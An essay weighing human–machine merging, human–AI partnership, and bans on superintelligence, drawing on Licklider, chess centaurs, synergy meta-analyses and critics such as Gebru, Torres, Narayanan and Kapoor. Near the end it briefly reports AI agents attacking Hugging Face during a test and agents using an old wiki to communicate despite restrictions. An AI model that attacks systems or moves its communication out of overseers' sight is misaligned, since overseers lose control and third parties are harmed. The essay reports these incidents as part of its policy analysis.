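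Conflict is a serious risk, though not a certainty, and it is hard to see how merging would remove it. Humans are already a single species and have fought one another throughout their history. Merged people could still fight each other, people who had refused to merge, and any AI that nobody had merged with. Altman's team needs members who care about one another, and connecting them to a computer does nothing to make them care.

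### The options that the argument leaves out

People might keep their authority and rights even if machines become more capable than they are. A prime minister usually knows less about medicine, war and economics than the officials who advise on them, but still gives the orders. Small children and people with severe dementia have the same right to life as anyone else. OpenAI's published plan is a version of this option, in which machines do most of the thinking and people decide its purpose.

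Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejected a future in which superintelligent AI keeps people as pets. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said people would have no say over the future of the universe even if the AI neither killed everyone nor propped up a totalitarian government. He said superintelligence was going to run the world, so the only question was whether it would be human or artificial. ForkLog reports the same view from him, that people who want to be more than household animals should join forces with machines, starting with brain–computer interfaces.

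Wiblin doubted that being looked after would be terrible. As a child he hadn't understood what the adults were doing, and he had enjoyed himself. Buterin answered that many people plainly want more than that, since people with tens of millions of dollars often keep working when they could retire. Wiblin thought such people got more than their share of attention because a quiet family life is not news. Both agreed that it would help to find out what people want. If people differ as much as this exchange suggests, some would find dependence unacceptable and others would enjoy it, so avoiding dependence is not a reason for everyone to merge.

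Buterin's stronger objection is that human control might not last. As long as any competition remains, the side that hands all its decisions to machines will beat the side that stops to consult people. Altman expects something like this. In March 2026, he predicted that chief executives, presidents and leading scientists would become unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI (Fortune, 2026). A president who signs whatever the machine recommends holds office without real power. Good rules might slow this loss of control, but anyone who prefers this option to merging has to explain how people would keep real control.

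People could also decline to build superintelligence. Chalmers leaves this option off his list because he is asking about a world that already has superintelligence. In the same paper, he says that the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion are human or machine motives, including a decision to prevent it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

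When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that fear of rivals, as in Vinge's argument, would keep the American government from trying. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that enforcing a hard limit would mean policing software everywhere by force, or putting the world's AI data centres under some global authority, with a degree of surveillance that he finds alarming. These are real drawbacks, but even Altman, who in 2017 thought the process probably unstoppable, now wants an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. Advocates of merging have a particular reason to support him, because slower development would give them the time they need.

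### Would merging be ready in time?

Merging with machines would not happen in time to keep up with AI, judging by its own advocates' forecasts. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports Musk's testimony that AI will be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. Altman thinks that by late 2028 there may be more cognitive capacity inside data centres than outside them. Implants have taken longer than Musk expected. In 2019 he hoped to have one in a human patient by the end of 2020, but *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine, describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first recipient on 28 January 2024. The implant changed his life by letting him move a cursor by thinking, but that is very far from making a person superintelligent, and the forecasts leave about two years to get there.

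The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that better surgery would close the gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that a calculator implanted in the brain is not much more useful than a handheld one, and that a true merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still one's own. He also thinks that combining people with machines helps only for a while. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but after that the human added nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for general intelligence to end before anyone knows how to merge.

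Chalmers answers the problem of timing by suggesting that enhancement could come after superhuman AI, if people design the AI to want to enhance them. This is possible, but it undermines the claim that people must merge to survive. They would first have to live as the AI's inferiors without merging, and they would survive only if the AI was well disposed towards them. By the time it offered to enhance them, the danger that merging was meant to avert would already have passed. They might still accept because they wanted to understand more or matter more, which are the reasons for merging that Chalmers's argument by elimination supported.

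Ball responds that the merge may need only wearable devices, or even just a breakthrough in interface design, much as writing changed human thought without surgery. An AI would be more useful if it could read some of what its user knows but has never put into words. Ball admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace, but argues that they may lose their primacy if they do not try. That is a sensible reason for research, and Buterin similarly wants people to explore about ten different paths at once. But a path can be worth exploring without being one that humanity can rely on to survive, and wearable devices would leave people and machines as separate as they are now.

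### Would the human part still steer?

Even if the technology arrived in time, Wiblin expects that a human brain would only slow down a superintelligent system. He asked Buterin to imagine designing the fastest possible way to fly from New York to London. Nobody would build the machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. The same pressure that makes companies and armies adopt AI would later make them drop the human from the hybrid.

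Buterin replied that intelligence is less like flight than it seems. Engineers can specify flight as a mathematical problem, whereas success in the world often depends on politics, bluffing and reading other people's motives, which human brains evolved over a long time to do. He added that AI developers are in a sense already building the aeroplane around the bird by training their systems on human-made text and video. But this second point counts against him just as much, because if a system can absorb what is useful in people from their recorded output, there is no need to keep a living person attached to it.

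Musk has given a different reply in several interviews. He argues that the cortex, which does the reasoning, is much more intelligent than the limbic system, which produces fear, hunger and desire, yet much of the cortex's effort goes into satisfying those drives. AI could become a third layer that serves the other two. This is the best answer available, because it shows that the slow part of a mind can set the goals while a faster part works out how to reach them. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can live without the other. A company would have built the artificial layer, which could run on its own. It would serve the other two only if it were designed to, so Musk would still need to solve the alignment problem that the merger was supposed to avoid.

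Buterin conceded that competition might eventually eliminate the human part of a hybrid, and perhaps consciousness with it. Wiblin thought the outcome depended on whether anyone could ban pure AI and insist on hybrids, which he called "a heavy lift". An authority able to enforce that rule everywhere could also forbid superintelligence altogether, but the argument for merging starts from the premise that no such authority can exist.

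## The case for keeping people and machines as separate partners

Working with machines as partners requires much less of people than merging with them. It involves no surgery and raises no doubt about whether the person survives, and anyone who dislikes it can stop. Chalmers and Musk would object that it also leaves people as slow as they are now. How much that matters depends on what people contribute. The classic account of their contribution comes from the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who expected machines to overtake people.

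### Licklider's division of labour

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his central idea from the fig tree, which only one kind of insect pollinates. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, so each species depends on the other while remaining a separate organism. He wanted people and computers to become just as dependent on each other. He did not count a machine that merely extends a person's arm or eye as a partner, because the person still supplies all the direction. He also excluded the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, whose designers had tried to automate everything and left human operators to do whatever the machine could not.

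In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle very unlikely events, which are individually rare but together too common to ignore. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model, tests it against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the other routine work between decisions. He hoped this would help people work out what their problem was and think quickly enough to keep up with events. With the computers of 1960, he wrote, a commander might formulate a problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer and receive twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle was over.

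Licklider's evidence was a study of himself. He could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting, and teaching an assistant how to plot. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable, and then saw what he needed within seconds.

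Licklider's 85 per cent figure is weakly supported, because it comes only from a record of his own habits, and he said he hoped he wasn't typical. His more important finding was that what he chose to attempt depended, to an embarrassing extent, on whether the clerical work was feasible. If clerical work limits which questions people pursue, a machine that does that work lets them pursue better questions as well as find answers faster.

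The partnership needed equipment that did not yet exist. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share it, perhaps through a network of "thinking centers". Memory had to become far cheaper, and users needed to retrieve information by pattern as well as by name. People and machines needed a surface on which both could write and draw. For spoken conversation, the machine would have to recognise about 2,000 words. Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle, because programmers had to give computers every step, whereas people give one another goals.

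Engineers have since removed all these obstacles, and people now state a goal to an AI in ordinary speech. But AI also does some of the work that Licklider's plan assigned to people, as he expected it would. He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, but that they should be the most creative and exciting years in intellectual history. He gave no reason to think the partnership would last, so anyone who proposes it as a permanent future has to supply one.

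### Larger partnerships

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve the whole system that a person forms with tools, concepts and methods (*Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart, 1962). *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a version published the following year, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Like Musk, Engelbart saw a bottleneck in the limited senses through which people take in information and the limited muscles through which they act on the world. But he looked for improvements outside the body, where a better method can help as much as a better machine.

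Vinge's projects for intelligence amplification were in the same spirit. Besides chess teams and computer-assisted art, he suggested bringing human intuition into mathematical searches that programmers usually left to machines, and giving people access to the network wherever they were. He wanted software that would make a committee more effective than its members, though he warned that in politics such software would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He thought the Internet was the project progressing fastest. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators could not have asked one another for help online. A few of his ideas went well beyond partnership, such as letting the brains of animal embryos develop with access to simulated neural structures.

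The most ambitious recent version of this case is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with a Google research team, reject the idea of a single machine improving itself until it far surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't know what they did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

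They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents, working in mixed teams they call centaurs. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with many other people in the afternoon. To keep order, they would rely less on correcting each agent, as a parent corrects a child, and more on institutions with defined roles. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge does, whoever the judge is. Some AI systems would audit others, because they believe no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

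The history supports the claim that intelligence grows through organisation, but it doesn't show that the organisation will keep needing people. A finding by Evans and colleagues suggests that it won't. When developers rewarded reasoning models only for correct answers, the models began to produce debates between several points of view within their reasoning, and Evans and colleagues attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to these debates. If a single model can produce such debates by itself, a society of minds can do without human members. Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop, but they defend this as good constitutional design, in which power checks power, and offer no evidence that a mixed society would do better work than one made up entirely of machines.

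### The record in chess

Chess offers more than a quarter of a century of evidence on how people and machines work as separate partners. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, organised a match the following year in which each player could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier at rapid chess without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

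In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop outperformed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. They beat grandmasters with better hardware because they were better at directing their machines to examine a position deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process, which is a good illustration of Engelbart's argument.

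The teams did have an advantage over machines alone, but it was smaller than the story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers from the same years, using a later, stronger program to judge the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances when he counted how often a player's move matched that program's choice, but slightly fewer than half when he measured the average size of the errors.

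A later simulation suggests that human judgement could still help a superhuman chess program. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) combined Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found considerable potential for the pair to outperform either program alone. But no person played on the team, and a trained network was better than a chess expert at deciding which program to trust.

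In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a reply to a discussion of Kasparov's article, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2010) pointed out that the famous tournament took place two years before a much stronger program, Rybka, came to dominate computer chess. He wrote that the human contribution "keeps shrinking", and expected most future improvement to come from the machines.

Correspondence chess permits engines and gives players a great deal of time, so every serious game is now a contest between two human–computer teams. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, before computers were useful, with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error. In August 2026, Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that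 players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws.

These draws show that a human idea now hardly ever decides a game at this level. As recently as 2017, Edwards beat the Russian champion with a prepared move that engines scored as a blunder unless they searched deeply. He thinks slow manoeuvring, over more moves than an engine searches, may be the main hope left. The draws don't show that people make the engines worse, because chess may simply be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case no partner could add much.

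Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that once the machine in a human–machine chess team is much stronger than the person, the person has few chances to improve its move and many chances to spoil it. They add that people still have useful skills, but different ones. According to tournament research they cite by Krakowski and colleagues, ordinary chess ability predicts a team's results less well once the engines are strong, while skill in choosing, tuning and managing engines begins to matter. But a machine might learn to manage engines too.

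### What happened in other kinds of work

A team can do better than the person in it and still do worse than the machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi express the difference in two formulas, in which P is performance, H is the human and A is the AI:

- Augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)
- Synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive if the person does better with the AI than without it, while synergy is positive only if the team beats whichever partner does better alone. Anyone deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs to know about synergy, because positive augmentation shows only that the person shouldn't work without the AI.

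In the largest study of the question before the spread of chatbots, teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g, on which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one). But they did worse than the better partner by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

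The teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but with only 34 results on creative work, the teams' lead there could be due to chance.

The relative strength of the partners mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When the researchers who ran those experiments used the same design to test whether people could spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69. The person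 made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the pool. A likely explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

If this pattern holds, AI progress will keep moving tasks from the group where teams gain to the group where they lose. Advocates of partnership can answer that hardly any of these experiments tested what Licklider proposed. Usually the AI answered the whole question, and the person then answered it again while able to see the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned each partner a separate part of the job in advance. Their teams beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but that average comes from only four results and could easily be due to chance.

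Training might help as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found tentative signs that teams did better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also received this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. That makes sense, because people who never see the outcome can't tell whether a convincing explanation was a good one.

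The newest evidence covers generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again beat people working alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in these the teams fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Teams that divided the work did better than the rest, which fits Licklider's plan, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

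The shortfall is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the better of two measured scores is often better partly by luck. But Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so most of the AI systems in these experiments were weaker than those people use in December 2026. With a stronger machine, the same human partner would have less to add. Both studies also leave out any task that neither partner could do alone, and an average is a poor guide to the very unlikely events that Licklider assigned to people. A doctor who slightly lowers an AI's accuracy in ordinary cases might still be worth having for the one case in ten thousand where the AI would make a fatal mistake.

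### The price of waiting for people

Even a person who improves the result takes time. Suppose that people must still do a fraction f of the steps at human speed, while machines do the rest s times faster than people could, and that each step waits for the one before. If every step once took equally long, the job now takes f + (1 − f)/s of its old time. The speed-up is therefore

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

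As the machines get faster, (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero but f stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/f. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of steps left to people | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 15% | 4.3× | 6.3× | 6.7× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

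The 15 per cent row uses Licklider's own figure, assuming machines could take over all his clerical work but none of his thinking. Even the best computer would have made him less than seven times faster.

The 10 per cent row shows why there is pressure to remove people. With machines 100 times faster than people, the job goes about nine times faster, and the machines spend roughly 92 per cent of the time waiting for someone to finish. Making the machines another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while letting the existing machines do the human steps as well would raise it to 100. So each improvement in the machines makes the next one less valuable and cutting people out more tempting. This is the arithmetic behind Buterin's warning that whoever stops to consult people will lose to whoever does not.

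Because a computer is so much faster than its user, Licklider proposed sharing it among many users. That keeps the machine busy but doesn't finish anyone's project sooner. And f may not stay small. If machines produce a hundred times as many results, people have a hundred times as many to judge, and someone then has to hire more judges, examine only a sample, or let the machines do the judging.

### Whether goals and judgement are worth the delay

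Defenders of the partnership can accept all of this and reply that speed is the wrong thing to maximise. If machines worked a thousand times faster than people, they could finish a ten-year medical research programme in about four days. If people kept 1 per cent of the steps, to choose the aims and decide whether the results were good enough to use, it would take about forty days. Most people would gladly wait the extra five weeks for a cure that a person had checked.

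People also have a claim to set the goals that doesn't depend on their abilities. The formula for synergy takes the measure of performance, P, as given, but somebody has to choose it. In chess the rules define winning, so a stronger player can replace a weaker one without any loss, but no rules define the purpose of a hospital, a school or a country. A machine might predict people's preferences better than they can state them, and it could point out that two of their aims conflict. But if it replaced their aims with better ones of its own, it would be doing a different job from theirs. This gives a reason for a lasting partnership, which Licklider did not supply.

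*AutoAnalysis* describes one example of such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question and fixed the rules for including a study in advance. AI agents then screened 15,495 records, picked out 2,403 for closer reading, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers. This is the kind of work Licklider had spent hours on when he tried to make six experiments comparable. But people did very little of the judging. They checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they called a sanity check, and an agent built on another company's model did a second round of checks.

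Judging is the weak point of the reply, because it takes skill in a way that having goals does not. The people who could not spot fake hotel reviews could not tell when to believe the AI either, and their approval lowered the score. Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof written in a language like Lean may be far too long for anyone to read, but a simple program can verify each line, and people need only make sure that the statement at the top is the one they wanted. Advice on a treaty or a new drug policy has no such checker, and people may learn whether it was good only years later, if at all.

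Evans and colleagues would give much of that work to AI systems, which would audit other AI systems on behalf of a court or a labour department. This could catch errors that no person would see, provided the auditors don't share the blind spots of the systems they audit. It would also move people one step further from the decision. If people approve reports they can't assess, the partnership will have become the semi-automatic system that Licklider contrasted with symbiosis, in which a human operator remains because the job hasn't been fully automated.

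Competition creates a further difficulty. Five weeks matters little to a whole society, but a company might lose its market in that time. Licklider himself thought it dangerous to count on a military commander having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. In such cases, the race that Vinge described may lead each side to remove people from the process for fear that the other will do it first.

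## The case for refusing both futures

Competition can push people out of a partnership with machines only while someone keeps building faster machines. Some critics think nobody should build them, and others think the machines will change the world too slowly to take it over. These critics reject the singularity, the merge or both, though few object to AI as a tool. Their reasons differ so much that a reply to one critic may not answer another.

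### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined "TESCREAL" as an acronym for seven movements with a following in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Longtermists think effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres meant the label as criticism, but Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while.

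Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres made their full case. Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children and who also developed transhumanism. They think the old attitudes survive in the movements' preoccupation with IQ, and they see a religious pattern in the hopes of paradise and fears of doom. Current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements, and Gebru and Torres believe this funding has motivated much of the race to build AI that can do anything.

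In the July 2026 article on merging, Torres asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and doubts that billionaires would let everyone in. Torres also thinks that uploaded people would lose their individuality, because they could share memories at a click, which would weaken the boundaries between them until everyone melted into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". That last step doesn't follow, because people who can share their memories may decide not to. The ownership question is harder to answer, because an uploaded person would depend on the computer's owner to keep existing.

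In 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, argued that left and right both accept the basic human predicament, whereas "up-wingers" would abolish it. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Alexander Thomas (2025) objects that this view treats technology as a way out of politics. If enough intelligence will eventually solve every problem, nobody has to argue now about who holds power or what a good life is. But calling a change an "enhancement" already assumes some idea of what a good life is. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) notes that transhumanists talk much more about longer lives and higher intelligence, which they can at least try to measure, than about well-being.

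Ozy Brennan agrees that the label picks out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. But in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan concludes that the real dispute is about facts, because people who expect AI to endanger humanity within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy, and others won't.

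Brennan is right that a genealogy can't settle such a dispute. Even if Gebru and Torres have every detail of the history correct, the eugenicists' opinions have no bearing on whether machines can design better machines. The history is also more mixed than the acronym suggests, since Thomas counts the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal among the forerunners of transhumanism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces the attack on TESCREAL to theological quarrels of the early and middle twentieth century, but those origins don't make the attack wrong either.

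Outsiders can't check most of what a company's chief executive says about its unreleased systems, so his interest in raising money is a reason for caution. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes this complaint about the industry's "prophets", who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. But some of what the companies say is less convenient for them. In November 2026 Anthropic told the American securities regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

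At least one of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on who is promoting AI. They say that nobody can properly test a system meant for every purpose, because a tester has to know what a product is for. This goes a little too far, since testers can look for particular dangers, such as help with making a bioweapon, without listing every possible use. But a system that passes those tests may still fail in a use nobody thought of, and the wider its purpose, the more such uses there are. Gebru and Torres therefore want engineers to build well-defined systems for limited tasks. This would rule out superintelligence but allow most of what Licklider wanted from a computer.

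### Stopping superintelligence before it exists

Supporters of a ban often share the beliefs that Gebru and Torres attack. They expect superintelligence and want to stop it because they think it could kill everyone. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban that would reverse the usual burden of proof. A government normally has to justify forbidding a product, but under this ban developers would have to convince scientists and the public before they began developing superintelligence.

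By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The range of signatories makes it difficult to dismiss the fear as one industry's marketing or one party's cause. But it is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, just as a list of eugenicists is not evidence that superintelligence is impossible.

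The campaigner Andrea Miotti thinks that slowing down would not be enough. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a superintelligence as a swarm of autonomous systems that no human can control, and argues that reaching one later would be just as fatal. That is true only if people learn nothing useful in the meantime. Miotti's case is stronger if the developers have no plan for using the time, and Zvi Mowshowitz says they have none. Some lab staff deny that they mean to hand control to AI and would rely on monitoring to keep control. Mowshowitz replies in *Being Against Handoverism* that this amounts to improving today's methods bit by bit and hoping for the best.

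On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze new AI models, which governments had not done. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they rely on California's law against unfair competition. They say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that fighting these dangers has forced the nonprofits to neglect other work. Much of their evidence is the defendants' own statements. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

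The plaintiffs want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. The order would cover far more systems than the Statement would, since even a slightly better translation program, nowhere near superintelligent, might violate it. But it would restrict far fewer people, because it would bind only five American companies. A judge would also need a way to decide which of two models was more capable, when models are often better at one thing and worse at another. And the plaintiffs have to show a present wrong, not just a fear about the future, which may be why they dwell on incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in their complaint.

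Meta declined to comment on the suit. In a separate case, Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A voluntary pause is much weaker than a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in the race can stop.

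One good reply from opponents of a ban is that, if AI would bring cures sooner, some people will die during the delay who could have been saved. Supporters of the Statement can answer that they would prohibit only superintelligence and still allow medical AI tools, though nobody knows how much these tools could improve medicine.

The other reply, from the technologist Ramez Naam, is that the remedy is itself dangerous. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, and thinks people are safer when many competing AIs check one another than when a few institutions tightly control the technology. An authority able to enforce a worldwide ban would be very powerful. But Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. So he and the signatories disagree about how dangerous one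 model could be, but perhaps not much about values.

The Statement also leaves unclear how anyone could ever lift the prohibition. Scientists can study weaker systems, but it is hard to see how they could agree that a superintelligence was controllable before anyone had built one. A conditional ban might therefore last indefinitely, which some signatories would no doubt welcome. The ban would still allow brain implants and working partnerships with AI, but it would remove the main reason to merge in a hurry, because there would be no superintelligence to keep up with.

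### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that both the enthusiasts and the prohibitionists misunderstand AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which nobody thought of as a separate species. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to adapt, and their jobs will increasingly consist of directing and checking machines.

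This is close to Licklider's partnership, but adds a reason to think it might last. It also leads to different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society resilient to accidents and misuse, and fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) begins its list of misunderstandings with the idea that "normal" means mundane or predictable.

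In September 2026 Narayanan pointed to programming as a test of his view. A year earlier, many people had expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other fields. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, and they are left with the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down.

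Those human steps limit how fast the whole process can go, as Amdahl's law implies. Narayanan welcomes this limit, because people can notice a mistake and intervene at each step. He would therefore regulate the process of AI building its successors without people, which he considers a better target for the law than superintelligence itself. OpenAI said much the same that month, writing of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Narayanan's proposal brings him closer to the supporters of a ban. By proposing a law, he also implicitly concedes to them that the human steps might not survive without one.

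The incidents of 2026 are also awkward for the theory. Slow adoption protects people from a product that customers have yet to install, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before reaching any customer. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security specialists and researchers who see a crisis of alignment. They also mention agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Good security could have prevented some of this, as it does with human intruders, but the two sides dispute whether it would contain much more capable agents.

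Some critics accept the slow timetable for AI but reject calling it "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A version of the same essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes their predictions that AI would not clearly surpass trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Another reader asks, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, what role human brains would have once machines had gradually replaced them in much of what people do, a question that electricity never raised.

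In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) usefully divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims, about self-improvement, superhuman ability and the transformation of the world. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case about the speed of the third, because hospitals and ministries do change slowly. Their case about the first two is weaker, since AI developers can adopt their own inventions the same day. Even if they are right about all three speeds, slow change may still leave people with little to do.

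### Human nature and dignity

Defenders of human dignity hold that merging could be wrong even if it were safe, voluntary and open to everyone. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on something all people share beneath their differences of talent, race and wealth. He calls it Factor X and locates it in human nature as a whole, including reason, emotion and moral choice. He sees no guarantee that people who changed that nature in themselves would still treat the rest as equals, or that the rest would have any argument to use against them. He later called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

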